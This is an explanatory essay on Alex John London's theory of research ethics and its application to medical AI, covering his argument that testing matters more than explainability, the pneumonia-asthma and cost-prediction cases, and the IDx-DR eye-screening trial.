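# Alex John London's research ethics applied to the testing and deployment of AI

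## What does London think research is for, and how does that apply to AI?

Research ethics covers how scientists may treat the people they study and which studies are worth doing. It developed around medicine, where doctors often have to act before anyone knows whether a treatment works. They usually find out through a clinical trial, a planned comparison of treatments in patients. Hospitals now face the same problem with AI, because a model that reads scans or predicts sepsis can go into use before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

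Alex John London is a philosopher who holds a chair in ethics and computational technologies, according to his Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Alex John London*. He argues that the moral reasons for testing drugs are also reasons for testing AI, and that testing a system matters more than making it explainable. He bases those reasons on a theory of what research is for, which he sets out in *For the Common Good* (London, 2022), a book built from more than two decades of his papers.

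### Why research ethics avoided a duty to do research

The idea that society has a duty to do medical research has a bad history, because it can seem to justify sacrificing a few people for the benefit of the rest. Walsh McDermott, an early critic of research oversight, accepted this in 1967, writing that when society's needs collide with an individual's rights, "someone has to play God." The philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted oversight, agreed that a real social duty to do research would override individual rights, but he denied that there was such a duty. He argued that cancer and heart disease kill individuals but society carries on at its normal death rate, so trying to cure them is good but not obligatory.

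London thinks Jonas's move, together with scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, left American research ethics with a narrow focus. It treats a study as a private arrangement between researchers and participants, which a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) checks for consent and risk. The committee's job doesn't include judging whether the question was worth asking or whether anyone can use the answer.

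One of his examples from the drug industry applies directly to AI. Suppose a firm owns four promising drugs for the same disease and runs four trials, each comparing one drug with usual care. An IRB could properly approve all four. The firm might then sell several of the drugs while no doctor knows which is best, especially if "usual care" differed from trial to trial. A single trial comparing all four drugs with one another and with usual care would show which is best and might expose fewer patients to harm, but it could also reduce the firm's sales. An IRB that reviews one protocol at a time has no reason to object to the four separate trials, even though they are wasteful.

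### The common good as shared interests

London argues that McDermott and Jonas both made the mistake of treating the common good as the good of society taken as a single body, with interests separate from those of its members. *Threats to the Common Good* (London 2003), an article on research into biological and chemical weapons, had already contrasted this view with a rival one, which became the foundation of the book. On the rival view, the common good consists of basic interests, which are the interests all people share in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan of their own. A mountaineer and a novelist might each be miserable living the other's life, but both need health, an education and freedom from domination to live either one.

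This change in the definition of the common good matters because an appeal to the common good can justify limiting what individuals may do only if the threat is serious enough and the means don't themselves damage the common good. If the common good is society's survival, ordinary disease is hardly ever a serious enough threat. When something is, the restriction on means protects almost nobody, because society can survive the loss of a few members. If the common good is instead people's basic interests, ordinary cancer is a serious enough threat. The restriction on means also becomes stricter, since a researcher who sacrifices a participant damages the interests that research exists to protect. London's account therefore supports a duty to do research but rules out conscripting anyone into it.

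London argues that a just society owes its members institutions that protect their basic interests, and that everyone has an equal claim on those institutions. To satisfy that claim, the institutions have to work. In health, often nobody can tell what works without carefully controlled tests in people, so justice requires research. London calls this the egalitarian research imperative. Research must have social value, meaning that it yields knowledge which helps institutions meet people's important needs. It must also show equal concern, meaning that researchers may not knowingly compromise participants' basic interests or give them less weight than the interests of the patients the study will serve.

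The real product of research is knowledge. A drug can be inert at one dose and lethal at another, so it is useful only once someone knows whom to give it to, how much, how often and with what monitoring. That knowledge is what economists call a public good, because one clinic's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it once it is public. A company that produces biased studies therefore wrongs the public even if no participant is harmed. London's model of research that serves the public is RECOVERY, the British trial of Covid-19 treatments, whose results changed hospital practice around the world.

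### Who owes the duty

If research is a duty of justice, somebody has to carry it out. London calls the sharing out of such duties the division of moral labor. The phrase first appears in a fairly narrow argument with the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who held that exploitative research should be legal when desperate people consent to it and gain from it and no one else is harmed. London concedes that even if illness gives a sick person a claim to help, it probably doesn't follow that the claim holds against a particular researcher who could help. That depends on how society has divided the work and what the researcher's part in it is.

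London introduces a wider set of stakeholders in the preface and describes their duties in the fourth chapter. Governments have the main duty, which is to set and keep adjusting the rules so that profit, careers and the wish for new treatments all lead people to produce useful knowledge. Companies may make money from research but may not use the research system for that alone. Citizens must hold their governments to account, refrain from undermining the system, and be ready to support it where the burden on them is small. Funders, regulators, patient groups and journal editors are also stakeholders because their decisions affect what everyone else can learn.

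In 2009, Adil Shamoo and the bioethicist David Resnik objected to an earlier version of this view, which London had developed for trials that rich countries run in poor ones. They took it to mean that researchers must rectify past injustice and promote the host nation's development. London replies in a footnote that they assign to one party a duty that many share. Researchers must address the host community's priority health needs and add to what its health system can do, but they need not put right every past wrong. This is convincing as a reading of his own theory. A practical worry remains that when many parties share a duty, each can leave it to the others, and everything then depends on governments doing their part. Resnik's later review of the book, excerpted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *For the Common Good*, credits London with showing that the field must widen to deal with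 questions of justice.

### Equipoise and the breast cancer transplants

Randomization seems to conflict with equal concern, because a doctor owes each patient good care but a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance. To address this, London adapts Benjamin Freedman's 1987 idea of clinical equipoise, a state in which informed experts reasonably disagree about which of several treatments is best. An individual doctor may prefer one treatment, as long as at least a reasonable minority of well-informed experts would recommend each treatment in the trial for that patient. Douglas MacKay, in *Review of For the Common Good*, quotes the formal version, which holds that a treatment is admissible so long as experts are uncertain, or in conflict, about whether some alternative dominates it as a way of protecting that person's basic interests.

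London's worked example is high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Doctors gave doses strong enough to destroy the marrow, then restored it with cells taken from the patient beforehand. In the 1990s, many oncologists thought this was the best chance for women with advanced disease, while others thought it added suffering without benefit. Whether a woman in a trial was randomly assigned to the transplant or to standard chemotherapy, she received what one group of experts would have prescribed for her anyway. The experts' disagreement made random assignment fair, and it also made the trial worth running because the result could settle the dispute. Randomized trials that reported from 1999 onward found no clear gain in survival. By then, thousands of women had undergone the procedure outside any trial.

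MacKay doubts that London's test works well outside medicine. In 2010 Zambia began giving poor households with a young child about $12 a month, and researchers randomized households to receive the money at once or later. They already knew that such grants improve food security and school enrollment, but not how they affect several other outcomes, including children's health. London's test would allow the study because of those unknowns, but it would also allow it if there had been enough money for everyone, and that seems wrong. MacKay would instead justify the randomization by the scarcity of money.

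London could reply using the book's chapter on international research, where he argues that participants are entitled to the most effective care that is attainable and sustainable in their community. A grant the government could afford for everyone would presumably qualify. But the participants' claim to it would then rest on attainability rather than uncertainty, which is close to what MacKay asked for. Hospital software raises the same difficulty, since a tool may plainly save staff time while its effect on patients remains unknown.

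### Joining a trial as a stag hunt

Even a fair trial involves procedures that don't benefit participants medically, such as extra blood draws. Some writers conclude that joining is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by refusing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. In London's illustration, two people who cooperate get 5 each and two who refuse get 2 each, but if only one refuses, that person gets 6 and the other gets 1.

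London says research has different payoffs. Someone who declines to join stays where they were, which he scores as zero. Let *x* be the effect of joining on a participant's own health and *y* the value they place on what the study will reveal. The study yields *y* only if enough others join.

| | Others join | Others stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **You join** | *x* + *y* | *x* |
| **You stay out** | 0 | 0 |

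Everyone joins if *x* is positive, and nobody joins if *x* + *y* is negative. If *x* is negative but *x* + *y* is positive, joining is rational for anyone who expects enough others to join. For example, if *x* is −1 and *y* is 3, joining with others is worth 2, joining alone is worth −1, and staying out is worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but not alone.

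The zero in the lower left corner is questionable. It holds if the study fails without you, and London asks readers to think of the players as small groups for roughly this reason. But a large trial may well fill up anyway, and people can then benefit from the knowledge without joining, since London himself calls it a public good. In that case, joining is rational only for people who value taking part, and he thinks many do. People give bone marrow to strangers and take up risky careers in medical research, and he sees no reason to call them irrational for putting a project ahead of their own health.

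There may not be enough such people, since many trials struggle to recruit. MacKay argues that if research is a duty of justice, then either people have a duty to take part or governments may make them. He even raises the possibility of making access to Medicare, the American public insurance program, depend on participation. London's theory rules out compulsion, because coercion violates the free and equal standing that grounds the duty. It does allow a milder obligation on citizens to support research, along with steps to relieve volunteers of expense and hardship. Without compulsion, however, some needed studies may never find enough participants.

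### Review as a public assurance

People in a stag hunt need grounds for trusting one another. London thinks prospective review, the checking of studies before they begin, can provide those grounds. People usually defend review on paternalistic grounds, arguing that participants can't look after their own interests, so a committee must do it for them. London thinks this defense misdescribes what review achieves and breeds resentment among the people review constrains.

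He points instead to two problems from economics. The first is that buyers who can't tell a sound used car from a "lemon" won't pay extra for a sound one, so honest sellers leave the market. People asked to join a study likewise can't easily tell whether it is sound. The second is the overuse of a shared resource, such as a common pasture. Research depends on public goodwill, and a team that abuses it benefits itself but leaves less for everyone else. Advance review gives people credible assurance that a study is worth joining and that they won't be mistreated in it. On this account, the committee serves competent adults who have good reason to want that assurance.

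IRBs can give only part of that guarantee, because they don't see the decisions companies and funders make long before a study reaches them, even though those decisions shape it. London therefore wants new institutions with a wider reach. The workshop report *Rethinking ethical reflexivity and oversight in health research through an ecosystem approach* has since used his research imperative as a starting point to examine what everyone in health research, including ethics committees, should change.

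### From patients to models

London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, applies the theory to AI through the doctor's duty to care. Because medical knowledge is incomplete, a doctor with the best intentions can still deliver something useless or harmful. Where knowledge is lacking, a duty to care means little without a duty to learn. AI ought to help, since it can extract patterns from more records than any doctor could read, but London worries that the way people build and buy it may hinder learning.

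AI research can go wrong from the start, because a group with a large dataset will tend to ask questions the data can answer, which may not be the ones patients most need answered. Health records are often designed for billing, and they also reflect past injustice. For example, London cites a finding that people of European ancestry supplied 81% of the samples in genome-wide studies and people of African ancestry 3%. A model trained on such data may work least well for the patients the health system already underserves.

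Old records also provide little evidence about what would happen if doctors did something new. In London's example, tobacco-stained fingers predict lung cancer quite well, but scrubbing them clean will not prevent it. The probability of an outcome *t* given that one observes *m*, written *p*(*t* | *m*), can differ from its probability if one intervenes to make *m* true, written *p*(*t* | do(*m*)). Many hospitals ignored this kind of difference when they used predictions of patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, so the system gave them lower priority than equally sick white patients. By contrast, software that detects diabetic eye disease has a clear route to social value, because it can help people sooner get treatment that doctors already know is effective.

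Choosing problems by their value means ranking them, and MacKay also doubts that London's theory can set priorities among studies without some principle about producing more good overall. Absolute priority for the worst off could use up the whole budget, and London is skeptical of the precise comparisons of welfare needed to calculate total benefit. The AI paper suggests involving patients, clinicians and others in judging clinical value as a system is developed. This procedure for discussing priorities is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to settle them.

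Duplication in AI development repeats the four-drug problem. Academic and commercial rewards favor building another model for a familiar task, so many teams build similar models and few go on to test theirs on new patients in working clinics. London calls such development "shallow." Hospitals end up with many products for the same task and no good way to compare them. This can increase arbitrary variation in care, which AI was supposed to reduce.

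Hype makes it harder for buyers to notice that a system is weak. London calls the medical profession's shared understanding of what its technologies can and can't do a "knowledge ecosystem." When that understanding is poor, hospitals trust weak systems and may also reject good ones simply because they are algorithms. His example is Watson, IBM's AI program, whose health business attracted millions of dollars from major medical centers. Admirers had called it the future of healthcare, but it was eventually "sold for scraps," a phrase London quotes. He gives the case only a few lines and relies on commentators for the judgment that it failed, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show which purchases better information would have stopped.

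London therefore wants funders to pay for collecting data to answer a chosen clinical question, and to reward long collaborations between computer scientists and clinicians over quick papers. He thinks developers should start from a task where better prediction would change a patient's care. Hospitals have to train staff in what the systems can't do, and keep monitoring the systems after installation because patients and practices change. During the pandemic, for example, sepsis-monitoring systems began to raise more alerts. Journal editors, researchers and regulators should agree on a standard statement of how mature a system is, including its intended use, any unvalidated uses, and whether anyone has tested it in real clinics with trained operators.

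Some of London's technical description is out of date, because he was writing about brittle models that each performed a single task, and the general-purpose models of 2026 are very different. His argument about incentives holds up better, since greater capability does not give a seller a reason to pay for a comparison with a rival's model. The 2022 paper mostly relies on the parties to do better voluntarily, whereas the book makes it a duty of government to change the rules where private interests diverge from the common good.

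## Why does London put testing ahead of explanation?

London's maturity statement would report how far a system has been tested, but many people who worry about medical AI ask first for an explanation. Deep learning systems, which learn their own rules from large numbers of examples, can be very accurate even though their designers can't say why a particular scan came back positive. Critics call these systems black boxes, and some want every medical system to be explainable, meaning it can provide reasons for its output, or interpretable, meaning people can follow its workings directly. In a 2019 essay for the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, London argued against making either a general requirement.

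### The argument from incomplete knowledge

His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Where people understand the causes at work, a good explanation is strong evidence that a decision is sound.
2. In much of medicine they don't understand the causes, so an explanation can be plausible and false.
3. A careful test can show that something works even when nobody knows why.
4. So in medicine, the grounds for trusting a system have to come from testing.
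5. A less accurate system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for needless tests.
6. So nobody should prefer simpler, less accurate systems across the board without good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for the loss.

London's model of good explanation is structural engineering. An engineer designing a bridge can calculate how it will behave under load and tell the town why one pillar has to stay where it is while another could move. Because those reasons reflect real causes, people who aren't engineers can use them to question the design and hold the engineer responsible for mistakes.

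Medicine rarely has theories that reliably explain why treatments work or predict which ones will. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a theory behind it. London draws on Aristotle's observation that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only theory.

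Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials showed that this theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't. The bone marrow transplants for breast cancer had a persuasive rationale too, and in each of these cases a doctor could have given the patient a good explanation.

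London adds that doctors are often black boxes themselves. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect. Researchers can at least run software on thousands of cases and count its errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because they can miss more cases. If a simple model catches 87 of every 100 cases of a disease and an opaque one catches 90, choosing the simple model means missing 300 more people among 10,000 who are ill.

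### The asthma patients

Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known case against London's view in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

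But a rule-based system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked. Sending such patients home because their predicted risk was low could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one error, but they feared others they couldn't see, perhaps involving pregnant women. So they chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

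Critics call the low score biased because it hides how much care these patients need. London replies that the model correctly predicts who is most likely to die given the care hospitals normally provide. Asthma patients really are at lower risk under that care, and the scores could help find patients for whom it isn't enough. For many patients, the records are a poor guide to whether they would die without that care, because everyone's outcome partly reflects treatment. His remedy is to work out what the data can predict, validate the system for that purpose, and use it for nothing else.

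Caruana seems to agree with much of this. His slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. The remaining dispute is over how anyone would discover the problem. A test on old records would miss it, since those records contain the same pattern. A prospective trial might reveal it only after asthma patients had been sent home.

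London could answer that asking how the patients had been treated would have revealed the danger without inspecting the model. But that would have revealed only a general danger, not which patients it affected. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the same kind of records, they found the asthma pattern. They also found suspiciously low predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had missed. This is good evidence that interpretability can catch errors before a trial exposes patients to them, and London gives it too little weight in his essay.

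The readable model also casts doubt on the supposed price of interpretability. It has the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is the outcome, *g* converts its expected value to a scale on which risks add up, and *β*₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one factor, such as age, changes the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of factors. A doctor can look at each curve and delete or redraw one that seems dangerous. This model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are much less readable, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched it. But the data consisted of 46 tidy measurements per patient, so the result doesn't show that a readable model could do as well on scans or free text.

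Caruana and colleagues also warn that readers will be tempted to read the curves as causal, though they show only correlations. London similarly worries that people who can see which factors a model uses may try to change those factors, although nobody has tested whether that helps.

### Predicting and intervening

London's example of tobacco-stained fingers shows how that mistake arises. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 50, 200 smoke, and half of the smokers but none of the nonsmokers have stained fingers. By age 60, 10% of the smokers, stained or not, and 1% of the nonsmokers get lung cancer.

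The cancer rate is 10% among people with stained fingers (10 cases in 100) and 2% among people with clean ones (18 cases in 900). Scrubbing everyone's hands would leave the total at 28 cases. Someone who took the 2% rate as the effect of clean fingers would wrongly expect the total to fall to 20.

If *t* is cancer, *m* is the state of the fingers and *s* is whether the person smokes, then in this example

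*p*(*t* | *m*) = Σₛ *p*(*t* | *s*) *p*(*s* | *m*)

*p*(*t* | do(*m*)) = Σₛ *p*(*t* | *s*) *p*(*s*)

The only difference is in the last term. Seeing someone's fingers tells you something about whether they smoke, but cleaning the fingers doesn't change whether they smoke. The pneumonia project had a similar problem. It needed the risk of death if doctors sent an asthma patient home, but its records mostly reflected the risk after intensive care.

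Prediction can guide action safely in some settings. London mentions AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which could explore millions of positions because the rules were fixed and fully known. Few medical problems are like that. A hospital trying something new often doesn't know all the relevant variables, let alone the laws that connect them.

The cost-prediction algorithm shows how much harm ignoring the gap can do. London describes it as scoring newly admitted patients, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied its use on primary care patients. Health systems used the scores to choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital with their later health. At the score where the hospital automatically selected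 patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The hospital wanted to know who would benefit most from extra care, which is a question about the effects of an intervention. It assumed that the sickest people would benefit most, and used future cost as a stand-in for sickness. Cost was a poor stand-in because unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. An algorithm could therefore predict cost very well and still harm Black patients by underestimating how sick they were.

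The case mostly supports London, because the researchers found the harm by checking scores against patients' health. But they also had to know that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost. A hospital can demand to know what any system was trained to predict, even if its calculations are opaque.

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Research Ethics Reimagined (*Scientific Research for the Common Good with Alex John London, PhD*), London said that the gap between prediction and intervention is less well appreciated than bias. People who worry that a system works badly for some groups usually assume that it works for others, but a system built to predict may work for nobody when it is used to intervene.

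### Testing as a protection against arbitrary power

London concludes that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks it has been validated for, much as a drug's label lists the conditions the drug treats. He thinks this protects people's freedom as well as their health. An opaque system could let experts impose their own preferences on patients without having to defend them. Philosophers call such arbitrary power over others domination. If a system may do only what tests have shown it does better than the alternatives, patients and doctors have a reason to rely on it besides trust in its makers.

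Others think legitimacy requires more. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a "political response" on which AI in high-stakes settings must be explainable to be legitimate. London's answer works well for diagnosis, where everyone wants a correct result, but less well when a system allocates scarce care. A patient refused a place in a program might accept that the cost prediction was accurate and still ask why cost should decide who gets in. The hospital owes that patient a defense of its rule, which the accuracy of the prediction can't provide.

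### What clinicians do with a black box

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give the most direct reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They accept that medicine's use of drugs whose workings are unexplained is a strong argument against banning opaque systems. But an accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician uses it well, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when the algorithm seems opaque, even after watching it perform well. Experts and people who have seen the algorithm make small mistakes are especially likely to do this. So a less accurate system that doctors understand might save more lives than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be what London calls a "lethal prejudice".

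They also point out that some clinicians don't want maximum accuracy. In one study, some pathologists wanted software that would direct them to suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then judge themselves. For that job, knowing why the software picked an area may matter more than a slightly better hit rate.

This is a good objection to the word "accuracy" in London's essay, but it is a weaker objection to his case for testing. He opposed only a blanket preference for simpler models, and he asked for trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. A trial could give one group of doctors the opaque system and another the readable one, then compare how their patients do. Until someone runs such a trial, the critics are right that accuracy alone doesn't settle which system to use.

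By the end of 2023, London had moved closer to their view. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, including London, write in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023) that "accuracy alone does not establish clinical effectiveness." They call interpretability and explainability desirable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for deploying a system. They also cite interviews in which clinicians often felt no need to know how a model reached its predictions, though some of these clinicians held mistaken beliefs about what it could do. A clear account of when the tool works and when it fails may correct those beliefs better than an explanation of its calculations.

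### Explanations after the fact

Another option is to keep the accurate black box and add a second program that explains its outputs afterwards. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the model did, and one study found that the explanations could look reassuring even for untrained models.

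*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), published in the same journal as London's essay, argues that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Human experts' accounts of their own reasoning often don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. The paper's best evidence is an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at spotting lung lesions when they saw highlighted images than when they saw the black box's output alone. With the highlighted images, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

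Other experiments they cite found the opposite. In one, explanations made people defer to the machine more, and in another, explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI. An explanation is therefore another feature of the system that may help or harm, so someone has to test it. London can accept the radiology result without changing his position in any important way.

Accountability is a harder problem for London. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that British clinicians must be able to justify their decisions, and that the law requires openness with patients after harm. A doctor can justify using a validated system by citing its record, as they can with lithium. But a patient whose cancer the system missed will want to know what went wrong in their case, and good average performance doesn't explain that. Doctors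 often can't explain what went wrong with a drug in a particular case either, so the objection is less decisive, but the patient's demand is still reasonable.

### The argument and the AI of 2026

In 2019 London contrasted deep learning with experts who reason from a model of causes, and in 2022 he wrote that the most mature systems classified things and predicted outcomes. The general-purpose models of 2026 also discuss causes fluently. When asked why asthma patients in the pneumonia records survived more often, they can suggest that those patients received intensive care. The claim that AI only matches patterns, without any knowledge of the subject, is no longer true of AI in general.

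His main argument rests on the state of medical knowledge and on what old records leave out, so it doesn't need that claim. A capable model can propose a cause that the records don't reveal, but its proposal is then a plausible medical theory like those that misled the surgeons. If anything, his warning is more urgent when machines can produce convincing explanations on demand.

In the Research Ethics Reimagined interview, London calls current models "incredibly capable" but describes a study in which models answered medical exam questions about a picture. When the researchers withheld the picture, the models still chose the right option more often than chance, and their accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Newer models may do better, but the exam score alone would not have revealed the problem in the old ones.

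London recalls the AI pioneer Herbert Simon saying that people can read an ordinary program line by line but would have to study a sufficiently complex one from the outside, like another being. He thinks AI has reached that point, so "we have to evaluate them kinda like a drug." A headache that goes away after a pill might have gone away anyway, so researchers use a control group.

The recommendation to use each system only for the tasks it was tested on depends more heavily on the older technology. It was easy to apply to software that only looked for eye disease, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and a doctor can give it a new one by typing a question.

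## What evidence would show that an AI system is ready for use?

To limit an AI system to its tested uses, we need to know what a test covers. Research ethicists Jonathan Kimmelman and London had already worked this out for drugs in *The Structure of Clinical Translation* (2015). They use the term "intervention ensemble" for a drug together with everything doctors need to know to use it, such as the dose, the schedule, the right patients and how to manage the side effects. They point out that a regulator who approves a drug is approving this whole package, as the label describes it.

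For each part of the ensemble, researchers want to know which value works best and where the treatment stops being useful. If a drug protects the brain best three hours after a stroke, for example, a doctor whose patient arrives after six hours needs to know whether the drug is still worth giving. Researchers look for these values in small, cheap trials, then run a large trial to test whether the resulting ensemble helps patients. A company that skips the small trials learns little if the large one fails, because it has ruled out only one of many ways to use the drug.

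### The eye-screening example

McCradden and colleagues apply the idea to AI in their 2023 framework. They cite a sepsis warning system that depended heavily on nurses whose job was to get the care team to respond to its warnings. A hospital that bought the same model but didn't have those nurses would have a different system.

The framework lists six things to establish about any system. Its worked example is IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to work without a clinician reading the image.

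| Element | What someone has to establish | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the system should benefit patients or the health system | Finding eye disease in ordinary clinics, so that patients reach a specialist in time |
| Task and outcome | What the system does and what staff do with the result | It detects more-than-mild disease in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis; staff refer positives and rescreen negatives in 12 months |
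| Performance threshold | What score counts as success, given the alternatives | Minimum scores fixed in advance, with eye doctors' results in earlier studies for comparison |
| Performance across subgroups | Whether it works for everyone it will be used on | No significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex; fewer false alarms in people over 65 |
| Limits of use | The conditions outside which performance will probably fall | Patients without symptoms, a standard camera, operators with four hours' training |
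| Monitoring | How anyone would notice that performance had dropped | McCradden and colleagues found no published plan |

Most of the right-hand column comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software. Certified photographers then took better pictures, which experts graded without seeing the software's results. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software caught 173 of the 198 who had the eye disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it catches) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears) was 90.7%.

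An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to less skilled photographers and less selected patients, and partly to a tougher standard of comparison, since the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, but the trial suggests it would miss about 13.

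McCradden and colleagues correctly write that the trial defined success as exceeding 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, but they omit its higher targets of 85% and 82.5%, which Abràmoff and colleagues call superiority endpoints. The lower figures were the minimums that the software had to exceed with statistical confidence. Its measured sensitivity was above 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the software exceeds the minimums and weaker evidence that its true sensitivity is above 85%. Both 75% and 85% are higher than the share of cases that eye doctors caught in three earlier studies (33%, 34% and 73%), although those studies examined different patients.

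A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common the disease is among the people screened. If *d* is the proportion who have it, then

share of positives that are correct = (sensitivity × *d*) / (sensitivity × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*))

McCradden and colleagues calculate that 73% of the software's positive results are correct, using a rounded sensitivity of 87%, a rounded specificity of 90% and a population in which 24% have the disease. Of 1,000 people in that population, 240 have the disease, and the software catches about 209 of them. It also wrongly flags 76 of the other 760. In a clinic where only 5% have the disease, the software catches about 44 of the 50 cases per 1,000 people and wrongly flags 95 healthy people. Only about 31% of its positives are then correct, even though its sensitivity and specificity are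 unchanged. The population is therefore part of what the trial tested, just as the patient group is part of a drug's label.

Even the 24% was partly a result of the trial's design. Partway through, the organizers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and 101 of the 198 cases came from that group. Of the 500 people recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 68% of positives would be correct. A false alarm here only sends a patient to an eye doctor unnecessarily, so a clinic might reasonably accept a rate of 31%. But where eye doctors are scarce, unnecessary visits would take appointments from people who need them.

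The trial didn't measure whether anyone saw a specialist sooner or kept their sight. McCradden and colleagues stress this gap because accurate detection doesn't always help patients. Computer-aided cancer screening reliably finds abnormalities, but many are harmless, and finding them can lead to anxiety and unnecessary tests. Later research has filled part of this gap for IDx-DR. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on eye-screening software, describes a randomized trial called ACCESS in which autonomous AI raised the screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. That is good evidence that the software gets people screened, though whether they then get treatment is a separate question.

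IDx-DR is one of the better-tested products of its kind. Its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. For several competing eye products, the best published evidence that *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found was an analysis of old images.

### The testing record

When London surveyed medical AI in 2022, most systems had much less evidence to support them. He cited a registry of models that predict heart disease, 58% of which had never been tested on data from outside the group that built them. Of 130 AI devices with FDA approval, all but 4 seemed to have been approved on the basis of retrospective studies alone, and none of the 54 high-risk devices seemed to have been tested prospectively. In a review of 65 randomized trials, about two-fifths of the prediction tools that had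 done well in earlier studies gave patients no benefit over routine care.

The last figure is the most informative, because those tools had already seemed accurate. On Kimmelman and London's account, a failed trial counts against the ensemble it tested, not necessarily the model itself. Some of these tools might have helped with a different alert threshold or a different team acting on the alerts. But a hospital that had installed one because of its accuracy would have brought its patients no benefit.

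Another review, *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (July 2026), reports a higher success rate. It summarizes an analysis by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomized trials of AI-assisted tools, in which 77% of the trials had results favoring the AI. Only 8 of the 39 trials had a low overall risk of bias, and only a third reported how patients responded to treatment, so the 77% may well overstate how often such tools help.

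A trial can also be rated "positive" for improving something only indirectly related to health. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review of 54 randomized trials, gives that rating to an American study of 168 adults with diabetes and depression. Those who got text messages that an AI system adapted to them increased their daily steps by 19%, compared with 3.9% for a control group. More walking is probably good for them, but the main result was a step count. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 studies of AI tools that advise clinicians, and only 5 reported any effect on patients.

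Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from breast cancer screening. The review *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI reading mammograms alone did no worse than the usual pair of radiologists, and one radiologist working with AI did better. The trial compared AI prospectively with existing practice, as London asks. But it measured cancer detection, and the history of computer-aided screening is a reason to want data on what happens to the women afterward.

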